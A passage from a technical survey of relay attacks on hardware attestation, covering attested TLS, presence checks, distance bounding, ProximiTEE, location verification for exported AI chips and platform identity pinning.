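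Sakurai argues that the necessary leak requires a physical attack, which would make the relay a consequence of a known problem. The argument excludes every other kind of leak by assumption. Sakurai regards bugs in the attested program as outside the scope of a TEE. Flaws in the TEE itself are either detectable through attestation or, if still unknown, defeat the TEE altogether. Sakurai also assumes that the server refuses weak algorithms and that V can confirm this from the measurements.

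A verifier has less reason to make these exclusions, because it loses its secret whether or not the TEE's maker was responsible. An operator may supply the signing key from outside, or a bug may expose it, as in the attack Kolga and Albers describe. Sardar and colleagues add that keys may be predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, and software might have used these numbers to generate its TLS keys. The draft does not show that this happened in any attested TLS product.

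The two sides recommend different remedies, each best suited to a different leak. Binding after the handshake helps most when only the signing key leaks, which is typical of the leaks Sakurai excludes. It helps least against an attacker who has opened the machine and can also read the traffic keys. Sakurai's remedy is to accept only machines that a trusted organisation manages, which addresses that attacker but not a bug in the program on a well-guarded machine. Sakurai also expects attestation after the handshake to prevent relays.

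The vendors' assessments fall between these positions. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their protocol was secure as long as the key stayed in the TEE, but that a system should not depend entirely on one assumption. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes the flaw to one way of binding evidence to a connection, not to the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare is a vice-president at Anjuna, which sells an alternative design, but the distinction is correct because the chip signs only true statements in the relay.

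### The dispute at the IETF

Sheffer, Mihalcea and three colleagues continued the withdrawn draft's work on attestation during the handshake in a successor, which had reached version 6 by September 2026. According to Sardar and colleagues, its two main changes are using a different value to bind the evidence and adding attestation after the handshake for repeated checks.

Sardar and colleagues object that the new value still does not include a secret shared by the two ends. They report that their ProVerif model finds the same relay attack against the successor, and that their separate pen-and-paper proof for version 4 also applies to version 6. They concede that the part after the handshake may prevent relays, but ask what the earlier part contributes. An early check could let a client end a connection before the handshake is complete. A client that waits for the later check before sending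 any data protects its secret equally well, so whether the early check justifies changing TLS depends on how often clients need to end connections early.

The researchers have a stake in the outcome, because Sardar also helped write the expat draft, which competes with the successor. Their own Internet-Draft is an individual submission, which anyone may post. The IETF's status page for an earlier version, Sardar (2026), *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, lists no publication stream and no responsible area director. The results have stronger backing. The papers passed peer review at AsiaCCS and ESORICS, the ProVerif models are public, and, according to the draft, other IETF participants have reproduced the attacks.

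The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is responsible for choosing between the designs. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter.

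## Can a person check that the chip is inside the machine in front of them?

A person can check that the chip is inside the machine if the chip has its own connection to the outside of the machine, or if a trustworthy label on the case shows the chip's key. Both depend on the manufacturer, so later designs use cameras, GPS receivers and fingerprint sensors that many phones already have.

In most of these designs, Alice is next to machine A, and a device she trusts acts as the verifier V. Malware may control A's screen, ports and network connection. Someone also has to vouch for A's hardware. Parno considers this reasonable for personal belongings but not always for a public kiosk.

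### A direct connection to the chip

Parno thought the most secure remedy was a new port connected directly to the TPM. Malware on A cannot intercept the exchange, and the port's special shape keeps Alice from plugging V into the wrong socket. The method also has no secrets to leak and no software to update. But manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector and pay for it, which Parno thought unlikely.

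Existing ports do not provide such a connection. A USB device cannot communicate until the computer contacts it, so malware on the computer can control the exchange. A FireWire device can read and write memory addresses on its own, but software on the computer determines which addresses lead to the TPM, and malware can change them.

A hardware button could start a piece of signed code that sets up a secure channel between V and the TPM. Malware cannot override the button, but V cannot detect that Alice has pressed it. If she connects V before pressing the button, malware can answer in place of the signed code and carry out a cuckoo attack. The computer would also need hardware to check the code's signature, because the code will need updates.

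Ding and Tsudik, in *Initializing trust in smart devices via presence attestation* (2018), suggest a light that only the chip can control. A steady light would show that the chip is active but would not reveal its key, so Alice could not tell whether V's evidence came from that chip. A blinking light could instead send data to V's camera. Ding and Tsudik doubt that manufacturers would reserve a light or port for security alone.

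Toegl proposed equipping the TPM with near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio used in contactless payment cards. *User-Based Attestation for Trustworthy Visual Sensor Networks* (Winkler and Rinner, 2010) describes how Alice would hold her phone within a few centimetres of the chip and write a nonce into one of its registers. The chip would include this nonce in its next quote. Winkler and Rinner conclude that the quote must then come from the intended machine.

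This holds only if malware on A cannot learn the nonce. If the quote contains the nonce in readable form, as in TPM 2.0, the malware can request a quote from A's chip, read the nonce, and send it to an accomplice, who writes it into M's chip with his own phone. M's quote then passes. The connection therefore also has to carry the chip's answer or public key back to V, which a dedicated port can do.

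### A key on the case or the screen

The manufacturer could print a hash of the TPM's public key on the case as a barcode for Alice to photograph, instead of adding a port. Garriss and colleagues proposed this for kiosks. The method comes from Seeing-is-Believing, which McCune, Perrig and Reiter presented in 2005 for connecting two phones. One phone displays a barcode containing its key, the other photographs it, and then they swap roles. A device without a screen can carry its barcode on a sticker.

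Malware that controls A's screen, ports and network cannot change a printed label. If the malware forwards V's challenge to M, M's key does not match the hash on the label, so V rejects the evidence.

Parno preferred a printed string of letters and digits to the other remedies that manufacturers might realistically adopt. Alice could type it into a simple device with no camera, which malware is less likely to have compromised than a more complex smartphone. But she has to type the string correctly, and a 256-bit hash is 64 hexadecimal characters long.

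An attacker can defeat either kind of label by replacing it. Suppose he covers the label on kiosk A with one for M's chip. If A has no malware, V rejects the kiosk because A's chip does not match the new label. If he has also infected A, the malware forwards the challenge to M, whose key matches the label, and V accepts the kiosk. He does not have to open the case. If he hides the label without replacing it, Alice cannot make the check.

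A key etched into the case is harder to replace, but Ding and Tsudik consider this approach unsuitable for resold devices because the previous owner may have installed malware. Malware alone would not defeat the check, since measurements from A's own chip would reveal it. The greater risk is that the previous owner altered the case.

Parno also lists restarting the computer and having its BIOS show the chip's identity on the screen or send it over USB. This needs no label, but Alice must wait until after the restart to connect V, or malware can deceive V. Malware that controls the screen could also imitate a restart, so cutting the power is safer. The larger problem is that many motherboards of the time did not protect the BIOS from malicious changes, and users could not tell by looking at a machine whether its motherboard did.

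### Presence attestation

In *Presence attestation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2017) looked for a method that needs no special port or label. Showing the chip's key on A's screen is not enough, because malware can show a different key and Alice does not know the right one.

They assume that A's processor has a root of trust that can measure and start a small program while the computer is running and protect it from the operating system. Their method has two parts. The *existence check* establishes that V is communicating with some genuine root of trust:

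1. V verifies the manufacturer's certificate and takes the root of trust's public keys from it.
2. V picks a random number r and a secret key k, encrypts both for the root of trust and sends them to A.
3. The root of trust decrypts them. It signs r together with a hash of the small program that depends on k.
4. V verifies the signature and checks that the hash is the one it expects.

The check still succeeds if malware forwards these messages to M, but only M's root of trust and the small program on M learn k. In the *residence check*, the program uses k to authenticate a report about its physical surroundings, which should match A's. The program has to read the sensors directly, which rules out SGX because programs inside it can't do so.

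Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of report. The simplest is a location from the GPS receiver, which V shows to Alice on a map. A relay to another city fails, but M may pass from the next room, because GPS is accurate only to within 5 to 10 metres. An attacker can also transmit false GPS signals, and indoors there may be no signal.

In the scene-based version, Alice picks an object, or writes a random number on paper, and photographs it with A. The program reads the image directly from the camera's memory, and V displays it for her to compare. Malware cannot insert a picture into the camera memory on M, but an accomplice can show A's picture on a screen in front of M's camera. Zhang and colleagues expect lighting and reflections to expose many such copies. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, which shares two authors with their paper, says a normal user cannot feasibly tell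 the difference.

Winkler and Rinner had designed something similar for surveillance cameras, which usually hang out of reach. A passer-by holds up a phone that displays a barcode with a nonce, and the camera's TPM signs a quote containing it. The phone then displays a second barcode, and the camera photographs it and signs the picture. The phone checks that the picture contains the right nonce. This avoids stickers, but malware on the camera could forward both barcodes to an accomplice, who shows them to a healthy camera on the same network.

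The sight-based version detects such copying by its delay. V displays a random picture, A's camera captures it, and the program on A returns the picture and the time this took. In the tests, V's screen took 16 milliseconds to display a picture, and the camera took 33 milliseconds per frame. An honest device needs at most one screen refresh and two frames:

16 + 2 × 33 = 82 milliseconds

A relay has to display the picture a second time, so with a similar screen it takes at least 98 milliseconds. In a two-way version, A also displays a coded reply to V's camera, and a relay has to copy pictures in both directions. The researchers tested both versions using a Raspberry Pi 2 (a small single-board computer) as A and a laptop as V.

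| Time in milliseconds | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for acceptance | 82 | 164 |
| Honest device, average of 50 runs | 64.0 | 127.5 |
| Honest device, slowest run | 81.7 | 156.3 |
| Relay, average | 129.9 | 248.3 |
| Relay, fastest run | 110.0 | 220.3 |

V accepted every honest run and rejected every relay. With only 50 honest runs of each version, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 6 per cent. The residence check took 132 milliseconds one-way and 201 milliseconds two-way. The existence check added about a second with a 1,024-bit key and more than five seconds with a 2,048-bit key. These figures leave out the time Alice needs to compare the pictures, a step the prototype did not automate. Zhang and colleagues did not study how reliably users make this comparison.

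The relay in these tests used ordinary digital cameras, and an attacker could buy faster equipment. The two-way version is supposed to detect even a relay with infinitely fast screens and cameras. According to the researchers' formula, this works only if the honest screen takes longer to refresh than the honest camera takes to capture a frame. A 60 Hz screen and a 120 frames-per-second camera would meet that condition, but the prototype's camera was slower than its screen. The formula gives a minimum of 147 milliseconds for an infinitely fast relay, which is below the limit of 164.

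An attacker could also avoid the extra display by placing a camera in Alice's room and connecting it directly to M. A privacy film on V's screen would make this harder.

None of the three versions works against an attacker who has extracted a genuine chip's private keys. Zhang and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. With those keys, the malware on A can decrypt k itself and report what A's own camera and GPS receiver record. A dedicated port or an intact label would expose this attack, because either one gives Alice the key of A's own chip.

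### A fingerprint as the challenge

An accomplice can show M a copy of a picture, but copying a finger quickly is much harder. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* therefore uses a fingerprint as the challenge. The fingerprint is not used to identify Alice, so she does not have to register it beforehand. A's fingerprint sensor must connect directly to A's root of trust, as in many phones, so that malware cannot supply a false reading.

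1. **Key.** A root of trust that is supposedly in A generates a key pair. V checks that the public key comes from a genuine root of trust and sets up an encrypted channel to it.
2. **Challenge.** Alice places a finger on V's sensor. V picks a random challenge and locks it in a *fuzzy vault*, which a sufficiently similar fingerprint can open. It sends the vault over the channel.
3. **Second reading.** Alice places the same finger on A's sensor.
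4. **Answer.** The root of trust opens the vault with its reading and signs the challenge. V verifies the signature.

If the key belongs to M, M's root of trust receives the vault but has no reading of Alice's finger. An accomplice can put his own finger on M's sensor, but his fingerprint will almost certainly produce the wrong challenge.

To make the vault, V turns the challenge into the coefficients of a polynomial P of degree 9. It selects 20 points in the fingerprint where a ridge ends or splits, encodes each point's position and direction as a number x, and calculates P(x). The vault contains these 20 pairs (x, P(x)), mixed with 200 random ones. Another reading of the same finger identifies at least ten of the genuine pairs, and any ten determine P and therefore the challenge.

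The protocol assumes that nobody has altered A's hardware, that V is trustworthy, and that the attacker has no replica of the finger used. He could make one from a stolen print, but Alice can use any finger or ask somebody else to take her place.

The encryption also matters because a computer could search the decrypted vault for the challenge. Ten pairs chosen at random from the 220 are all genuine about once in 320 billion tries, which is few enough for a computer to work through. An attacker who had extracted a genuine chip's keys could decrypt the vault and run this search.

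The researchers built a prototype on a Raspberry Pi 2 with an external fingerprint sensor. They replaced the direct connection with a small hypervisor that blocked the operating system's access to the sensor. Opening the vault took 1.14 seconds on average, and signing took 0.08 seconds.

In the paper's tests on a public fingerprint database, a polynomial of degree 9 produced almost no false matches, but only 80 per cent of genuine pairs matched. Alice would therefore have to repeat about one honest check in five. The paper's proof that the protocol accepts honest devices assumes that two readings of the same finger always match, which these results contradict.

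A successful check applies only to the key that V checked. If A's TEE uses a new key for each session to protect privacy, Alice has to repeat the check every time.

### When the chip is removable

The designs so far assume that the chip in A receives its measurements from A. Manufacturers normally solder the TPM to the motherboard, where the computer's fixed startup code provides the first measurement. In *simTPM*, Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel (2019) built a TPM into a phone's SIM card instead. This lets users move the TPM to a new phone, but it also lets a thief move it to another phone.

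An attacker who gets hold of the card can insert it into his own machine and feed it the measurements of trusted software, as he could with any TPM he controls. The card then signs a quote with these values and may also release *sealed* secrets, which a TPM decrypts only when its registers contain particular values. Checking the chip's key, for example against a printed hash, does not reveal this attack, because the key still matches when the chip is in the wrong machine.

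Chakraborty and colleagues propose that the card accept measurements and requests only over an encrypted channel to the phone's TEE, which proves its identity with a key that the phone's manufacturer has certified. The attacker's own machine has no such key. If the card accepts any certified phone, the attacker can still move it to another genuine phone, but he can't falsify the measurements without breaking that phone's TEE or secure boot. The owner can prevent this by restricting the card to one phone's key. The main drawback is that the card can't receive measurements until the TEE has started, so the startup code must save the earliest ones and pass them on later.

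The card could instead send the startup code a nonce and time the answer. In 30 tests, honest answers took between 563 and 894 microseconds. With a limit of 721 microseconds, 83 per cent of them would arrive in time, but a relay could add up to 158 microseconds and still meet the limit. Chakraborty and colleagues concede that this makes relay attacks feasible.

### Someone has to be at the machine

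A customer who rents a confidential VM cannot plug a device into the server, read its label or touch its sensor. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* adapts the fingerprint protocol for a remote verifier, V. The protocol uses a phone whose root of trust V has already identified. A person takes the phone to the new machine and places the same finger on both sensors. The phone sends its reading to V over an encrypted channel, and the rest of the protocol is unchanged. Malware on the phone does not undermine the protocol as long as the phone's root of trust is intact.

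V still has to trust the person to use the right machine. In a data centre, this person would usually be an employee of the provider, who could touch the sensor on one server while the customer's VM runs on another. Ding and Tsudik add that existing presence checks handle one device at a time, which is already inefficient for an office full of devices. An independent inspector could replace the employee, but would have to visit each server and repeat the check whenever its key changed.

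## Can response time show that the chip is nearby?

Response time can show that a chip is nearby if the chip answers quickly and takes almost the same time for every answer. TPMs are too slow and irregular for this, but researchers have made the method work for SGX. More precise timing does not help against an attacker who has extracted a key.

### Distance bounding

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer limits how far away the responder can be. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) builds a protocol on this fact. The chip first picks a string of secret bits and commits to them, so that it cannot change them later. V then sends one random bit. The chip combines that bit with its next secret bit and returns the result at once, and V measures how long the reply took. After n such rounds, the chip reveals its bits and signs a record of the whole exchange, so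 the slow signing step is not part of the measured time.

If M is far away, its bits reach V too late. A can guess each bit instead, but each guess has only a one in two chance of being right, so A passes n rounds with probability 1/2^n. For 20 rounds, that is about one in a million.

From each round, V calculates an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ c(t − t_proc)/2

Here d is the chip's distance, c is the speed of light, t is the round-trip time and t_proc is the time the chip needs to process the challenge. Dividing by two accounts for the journey there and back. If t is 5 microseconds and t_proc is 3, the chip is at most 300 metres away.

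V has to subtract the shortest processing time that any responder could achieve. If V subtracts 3 microseconds but the attacker's chip needs only 1, the spare 2 microseconds allow the chip to be 300 metres farther away than V calculates. *An optimal distance bounding protocol based on pre-computation* calls for very short processing times because an attacker could otherwise gain time by overclocking the chip. The table shows how far away a responder can be for a given amount of spare time. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of c.

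| Spare time | Hidden distance in vacuum | Hidden distance in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | 100 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 100 milliseconds | 15,000 km | 10,000 km |

Checking a distance of a few metres requires timing accurate to billionths of a second. In *An RFID distance bounding protocol*, Hancke and Kuhn present a design for contactless tags and point out that such timing requires special arrangements in the radio hardware. They describe the result as a limit on the distance to whoever holds the secret. That holder is certain to be the chip only if nobody has copied the secret out of it.

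### Parno's objection

Parno considered distance bounding as a way to keep malware on A from using a remote TPM, but ruled it out because the TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more to perform an operation that identified them. Light travels 150,000 km in half a second, almost four times around the Earth.

V could subtract a long processing time if it were constant, but Parno also found that it varies considerably, both on a single TPM and between brands. Light takes about 134 milliseconds to follow the Earth's surface to the opposite side and back, so if V's estimate of the processing time could be off by that much, M could be anywhere on the planet. Even an estimate accurate to 1 millisecond, or 0.2 per cent of half a second, would allow a relay across 150 km. A verifier that accepts several brands also has to wait for the slowest one, while the attacker can choose the fastest for M.

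Brands and Chaum avoided the problem by taking the signature out of the timed part. That was not possible with a TPM, because its fixed set of commands does not include a rapid exchange of single bits.

### Timing a long run of quotes

In 2011, Fink, Sherman and colleagues tried in *Catching the Cuckoo* to make the method workable by timing many TPM quotes together. A relay delays every exchange, so its delays add up, while random variations partly cancel out.

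In their scenario, the attacker steals a public kiosk and replaces it with an impostor that forwards all challenges to the stolen kiosk. The user's smart card already stores the public key of the kiosk's TPM, but the key does not help it detect the impostor, because the signatures come from the right chip.

1. The card sends a nonce, and the TPM signs a reading of its own clock.
2. The card requests a series of quotes, each with a new nonce.
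3. The TPM signs a second clock reading.
4. The card verifies the signatures and compares the elapsed time with times recorded earlier under controlled conditions.

If the check succeeds, the card releases a passphrase to show the user that the kiosk is genuine. Otherwise it releases a different one as a warning.

Fink and colleagues measured the two halves of the path separately. They timed the link between the computer and its TPM on a Dell desktop, in several hundred runs of 200 exchanges each. A run took about 149 seconds, or 0.74 seconds per quote. They timed the link between the computer and the smart card in 1,600 runs of 200 simple messages. The combined standard deviation was 0.50 milliseconds, so they set the limit at 0.82 milliseconds above the expected time for a whole run. In a one-tailed test at the 95 per cent level, 5 per cent of honest runs should exceed such a limit.

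A run transfers about 1.5 megabytes. To forward this within 0.82 milliseconds, the attacker would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second. Fink and colleagues concluded that the attacker would have to use a cable, which somebody inspecting the kiosk would see. Their calculation leaves out the time the signals spend travelling. Divided among 200 exchanges, 0.82 milliseconds leaves 4.1 microseconds for each, enough for light to travel about 600 metres and back. If the 0.82-millisecond limit held, it would therefore be even stricter than the required link speed suggests.

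However, the limit is too strict for honest machines. The TPM times fell into groups 4 milliseconds apart, and Fink and colleagues used only the largest group to calculate the variation. Of the 398 TPM runs they list, 46 were in slower groups and would have set off a false alarm. The smart card times formed two groups of almost equal size, 0.6 seconds apart. If the same card can fall into either group, V has to allow an extra 3 milliseconds per exchange, which would hide a relay across 450 km.

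They acknowledge that false alarms are likely but leave measuring the rate to later work. They also did not test the complete path from card to TPM, so they have no measured rate for missed attacks. A user would have to wait two and a half minutes for the result.

### A small device beside the processor

SGX can run a program the developer chooses, so the timed exchange can be much simpler than a signature. *ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2020) attaches a small trusted device to A's USB port to time the exchange.

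1. V sets up a secure connection to the device, whose public key it knows from a certificate.
2. The device performs ordinary SGX attestation with the enclave and learns the enclave's public key.
3. The device and the enclave set up an encrypted channel.
4. The device sends a random number r, and the enclave returns r + 1. They do this 50 times.
5. The device accepts the enclave if at least 15 answers arrive within 186 microseconds.

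V then communicates with the enclave through the device. The signature is complete before timing starts, and computing an answer takes only 6 to 10 microseconds, or up to 20 when the processor is fully loaded.

Puddu's doctoral thesis reports 20 million timed rounds, some with the enclave on A and others with a simulated relay. The simulation favoured the attacker. M was connected to A by a one-metre Ethernet cable and had its answers ready in advance. Puddu also halved the measured network delays in case an attacker had a faster network card.

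| | Enclave on A | Relay to M |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 185 microseconds | 264 microseconds |
| Range of 95 per cent of responses | 150 to 200 microseconds | 209 to 650 microseconds |
| Calculated probability of passing 50 rounds | 0.999999977 | 3.55 × 10^−34 |

An honest machine would fail about once in 43 million checks. The attacker's chance of passing is far too small to observe in 20 million rounds, so it has to be calculated by combining the chances for single rounds. That figure applies only to the simulated link, because an attacker with a faster link would gain time in every round, not just in a few lucky ones.

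The result also depends on ordinary network cards and operating systems being slow, which is why the device can detect a relay over one metre. The attacker cannot replace A's network card, since Puddu assumes he has no physical access to A. The speed of light matters less than the term "distance bounding" suggests. After 6 microseconds of processing, the limit of 186 leaves 180, enough for light to travel 27 km and back. A relay over the internet would be much easier to detect, because even well-connected data centres in the same region are at least a millisecond apart.

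After the first check, the device keeps sending challenges, about 83 a second, and ends the connection if two recent answers take 205 microseconds or longer. The owner can therefore withdraw trust from a machine by unplugging the device. Puddu expects false alarms to cause only about two minutes of downtime in ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis's own figure for the probability of a false disconnection, 1.6 × 10^−4, which is the square of the probability that one honest answer is too slow. By that figure, 1.3 per cent of honest answers would be too slow, or about one every second.

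### A neighbour in the rack, a faster chip and a copied key

Some data centres connect their servers with InfiniBand, a type of network that can deliver a message in as little as 7 microseconds. Response times over the prototype's USB connection vary by 10 to 20 microseconds, so Puddu concedes that the prototype cannot detect every relay between such servers. A device that uses the faster PCIe connection inside the server might detect them, because PCIe delays can be as low as 1 microsecond.

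Puddu considers a relay within the rack less harmful than one over the internet, because an attacker usually has much the same control over both servers in a rack. If M is on the attacker's own premises, he can open it. He can also keep it until researchers discover a new flaw in SGX, then use that flaw to extract the secret V sent to M, even if the owner of A removed the malware a year earlier. This reasoning applies to an outsider who has broken into A, but not to a dishonest data-centre operator, who can put a server he has already opened in the next slot. The device would correctly find that this server is nearby.

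A faster chip helps an attacker little against ProximiTEE. Even a chip that answered instantly would save no more than 20 microseconds, and the simulated attacker already had this advantage. With the TPM in *Catching the Cuckoo*, a chip that was only 1 per cent faster would save 7.4 milliseconds per quote, enough to hide a relay across 1,100 km.

Timing cannot detect an extracted key (form 3 of the attack), because malware can use it to imitate an SGX processor on A itself. Dhar and colleagues therefore propose a different procedure for this case, which the owner carries out once:

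1. The owner restarts A from the device, which loads a minimal operating system without network functions, and presses a button on the device to confirm.
2. This system starts a small enclave, and the device gives the enclave a random key.
3. The enclave seals the key, which means encrypting it so that only the same enclave on the same processor can recover it. The device stores the sealed copy.
4. A restarts with its normal operating system.

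For later checks, the device sends the sealed copy back. An imitation on A cannot open it, even with keys from other SGX processors. The real enclave opens it and then checks the program that V wants to use through SGX's local attestation, which works only between enclaves on the same processor.

The protection comes from a secret that only one processor can recover, and timing only confirms that the device is still plugged in. The protection works only if A's BIOS is trustworthy and the attacker has not extracted the keys of A's own processor. As with the presence checks, someone also has to attach the device to the right machine.

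### Locating exported AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers have moved many to prohibited destinations. Response times could reveal where a chip is without an inspector on site. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined how regulators could use such checks. In the usual design, *landmark* servers at known locations send challenges over the internet, and the chip signs its answers with a built-in key.

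*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the effectiveness of this method as high and estimates that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version for its Blackwell chips, and a simple prototype has worked on its H100. A committee of the House of Representatives passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would require some form of location check on exported chips, but it does not specify that the check must use response time.

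One use that IAPS lists is verifying that a chip is not in a particular place. Timing can do this only indirectly, by showing that the chip is near somewhere else. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives an answer after 4 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 400 km, so it cannot be in China. If the answer takes 60 milliseconds, the chip is within 6,000 km. It could be in China, but it could also be in Singapore, because the owner can delay an answer for as long as he likes. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes response time as one-sided evidence because a dishonest host can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster. With several landmarks, the chip must be where their circles overlap, but the owner can enlarge any circle by delaying the answer.

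Accuracy depends on how close the nearest landmark is. The same paper reports locating an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and an older V100 to within 298 km where landmarks were further apart. According to The Decoder, Nvidia's system is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That can be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

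#### Relaying the challenge

A smuggler could keep a connection at the approved site and forward the landmark's challenges to the chip abroad. The extra distance adds delay, but V's limit has to allow for ordinary internet routes, which are often indirect. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker could shorten response times by leasing dark fibre (unused cable) for a direct link. He could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. They recommend many landmarks near countries where smuggling is likely and a central register of where each chip should be.

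*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a 5G mobile radio into the chip's package so that its answers avoid the internet route. The chip answers through a base station that a licensed carrier runs at the approved site. V sets its time limit so that 99.9 per cent of honest answers pass. An attacker can use a relay undetected if the delay it adds fits within the difference between this limit and the fastest honest response time. In simulations, this difference was 39.28 milliseconds on ordinary 5G, equivalent to 3,928 km of fibre, and 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km, on a 5G service designed for short delays.

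| Length of the relay | Answers rejected, ordinary 5G | Answers rejected, low-delay 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary 5G performs so badly because a device may transmit only at fixed intervals, in this case every 10 milliseconds. A relayed answer that is ready a few milliseconds later than an honest one is often sent in the same transmission slot, which hides the relay's delay.

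Repeated checks can detect shorter relays. Rajaraman and colleagues flag a chip if at least 9 of its last 1,000 answers are late. This rule caught all 20 simulated chips with a 100 km relay and 14 of 20 with a 50 km relay. A stricter rule that permanently disables a chip after one late answer would have shut down 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, so their system instead suspends a chip until it passes again. The simulated base station served a single chip and had no other traffic, so response times could be less regular in a busy data centre.

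#### Moving the chip but not the key

All these checks locate the key that signs the answer. If a smuggler extracts that key from the chip, he can leave a decoy with the key at the approved site and run the chip abroad. The decoy answers quickly because it is at that site, and a denser network of landmarks would only locate the decoy more precisely. Avellar and Grunewald do not list this attack among the ways to evade the method, and Rajaraman and colleagues exclude it by assuming that nobody can tamper with the chip's package.

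*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes replacing the key with a physical property that is harder to copy. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which a chip's many processing units reach a shared counter. Before each chip is sold, the registrar records this order for many starting values, and V later asks the chip to repeat the test with one of those values. In a trial with 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single test identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and using the better result from two tests identified it every time.

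However, each test takes about 2.9 seconds, so Parno's objection applies again. A smuggler who makes the test run 1 per cent faster, perhaps by overclocking, gains 29 milliseconds and can hide a relay over 2,900 km of fibre. To locate the chip to within 100 km, V would have to know the running time to within 0.03 per cent. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an attacker might speed up the test or simulate the chip, and that they have not yet ruled out either.

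## Can the verifier accept only machines it knows?

A verifier can reject all but known machines, because evidence can normally be traced to one chip. On a user's own PC, this check is enough to stop a cuckoo attack. A remote service also needs session binding, because an attacker can forward the challenge to a known machine.

In platform identity pinning, V keeps a list of trusted chips and rejects evidence from any other chip, even if the signature, measurements and nonce are correct. This prevents an attacker from buying a server of an accepted type, opening it at home and using it as the responding machine. Meta added such a restriction to WhatsApp's AI system after the Trail of Bits audit.

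### Identifiers and where V finds them

| Platform | Identifier | Where V finds it |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Endorsement key | In the manufacturer's endorsement certificate, separate from the quote |
| Intel SGX and TDX | Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) | In Intel's certificate for the processor-specific key |
| Intel SGX and TDX | Platform Instance ID (PIID) | In the same certificate, but not for every server |
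| AMD SEV-SNP | CHIP_ID | In the report |
| Arm CCA, Arm's design for confidential VMs | Platform instance ID | In the platform token, which is part of the evidence |

The owner of a PC pins the TPM's attestation key because the endorsement key does not sign quotes. When she sets up the PC, her checking device can verify that both keys are in the same TPM, as a certificate authority would. The device then stores the public attestation key. If the TPM later generates a new attestation key, the device repeats the procedure with the same endorsement key.

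An Intel quote normally comes with the certificate for the processor-specific key. Intel's certificate specification (2020) requires this certificate to include a 16-byte PPID, which stays the same when the firmware changes. The PIID also survives firmware updates, but the owner can replace it through a factory reset. The specification includes the PIID only in certificates for platforms with several processor packages, although *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* assumes that every Intel quote already contains one.

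None of these identifiers is secret, and anyone who receives a quote from a listed server can read its PPID. Pinning still stops an attacker who has extracted a key from his own server, X. He can sign any measurements and report data he likes, but Intel's signed certificate, which he cannot alter, ties the key to X's PPID. V rejects the quote because X is not on its list.

AMD's identifier needs more care because it is in the report itself, so an attacker with X's attestation key could sign a forged report containing a listed chip's CHIP_ID. V has to check that the certificate belongs to the chip with that CHIP_ID. V can do this because each chip-specific certificate covers the attestation key of one physical processor with particular firmware, as the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains. The same precaution applies to Arm's platform token.

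### Four ways to publish the list

A person with one PC can keep her own list of known machines, but a cloud customer usually doesn't know which of the provider's servers will run her VM, so she needs someone to vouch for all of them.

#### AMD's provider key

AMD lets a cloud provider replace the chip's own attestation key with a *versioned loaded endorsement key* (VLEK). AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes this key as unique to a provider and a firmware version. The key's certificate identifies the provider but not the chip. V therefore needs to know only the provider's name, and the provider can add servers without telling V.

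The key comes from a secret that AMD and the provider share, according to a draft at the IETF (2024). Each processor receives the secret in encrypted form and decrypts it internally. Many servers have the same key, so an attacker who extracted it from one could imitate all the provider's servers with that processor model and firmware version. A chip-specific key would let him imitate only one server.

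#### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that the server with a particular PIID belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, an Internet-Draft by three Intel employees (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 23, 2026), specifies its format. V compares the PIID in the endorsement with the one in the evidence. If they match, V learns the owner's name.

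The owner, a cloud provider or a company that manages servers for others can sign these endorsements, but Intel does not. The signer need not be the owner named in the endorsement, so anyone can sign one that names a well-known cloud provider as the owner. Bronk and colleagues require V to obtain the signer's root certificate separately and leave V's policy to determine which signers may vouch for which owners.

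Providers also need a way to recognise their own servers. *Mind the Gap*, an essay by Flashbots, which operates BuilderNet, describes Intel's solution. Each processor has a permanent registration number, and the provider keeps an inventory of the numbers in its fleet. An Intel-signed manifest lists which processors belong to a PIID. If maintenance changes the PIID, the provider checks the manifest against its inventory before signing a new endorsement.

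#### TEE Anchor

POE works only for SGX and TDX. *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai's proposal, also covers SEV-SNP and Arm CCA. It uses ordinary X.509 certificates, the format websites use, which any organisation can issue for its own machines.

1. **Extraction.** An administrator validates the manufacturer's certificate or the machine's report and reads the chip's identifier from it.
2. **Certification.** The organisation signs a certificate that contains this identifier and the type of TEE, and makes it available to verifiers.
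3. **Attestation.** V checks the machine's evidence in the usual way.
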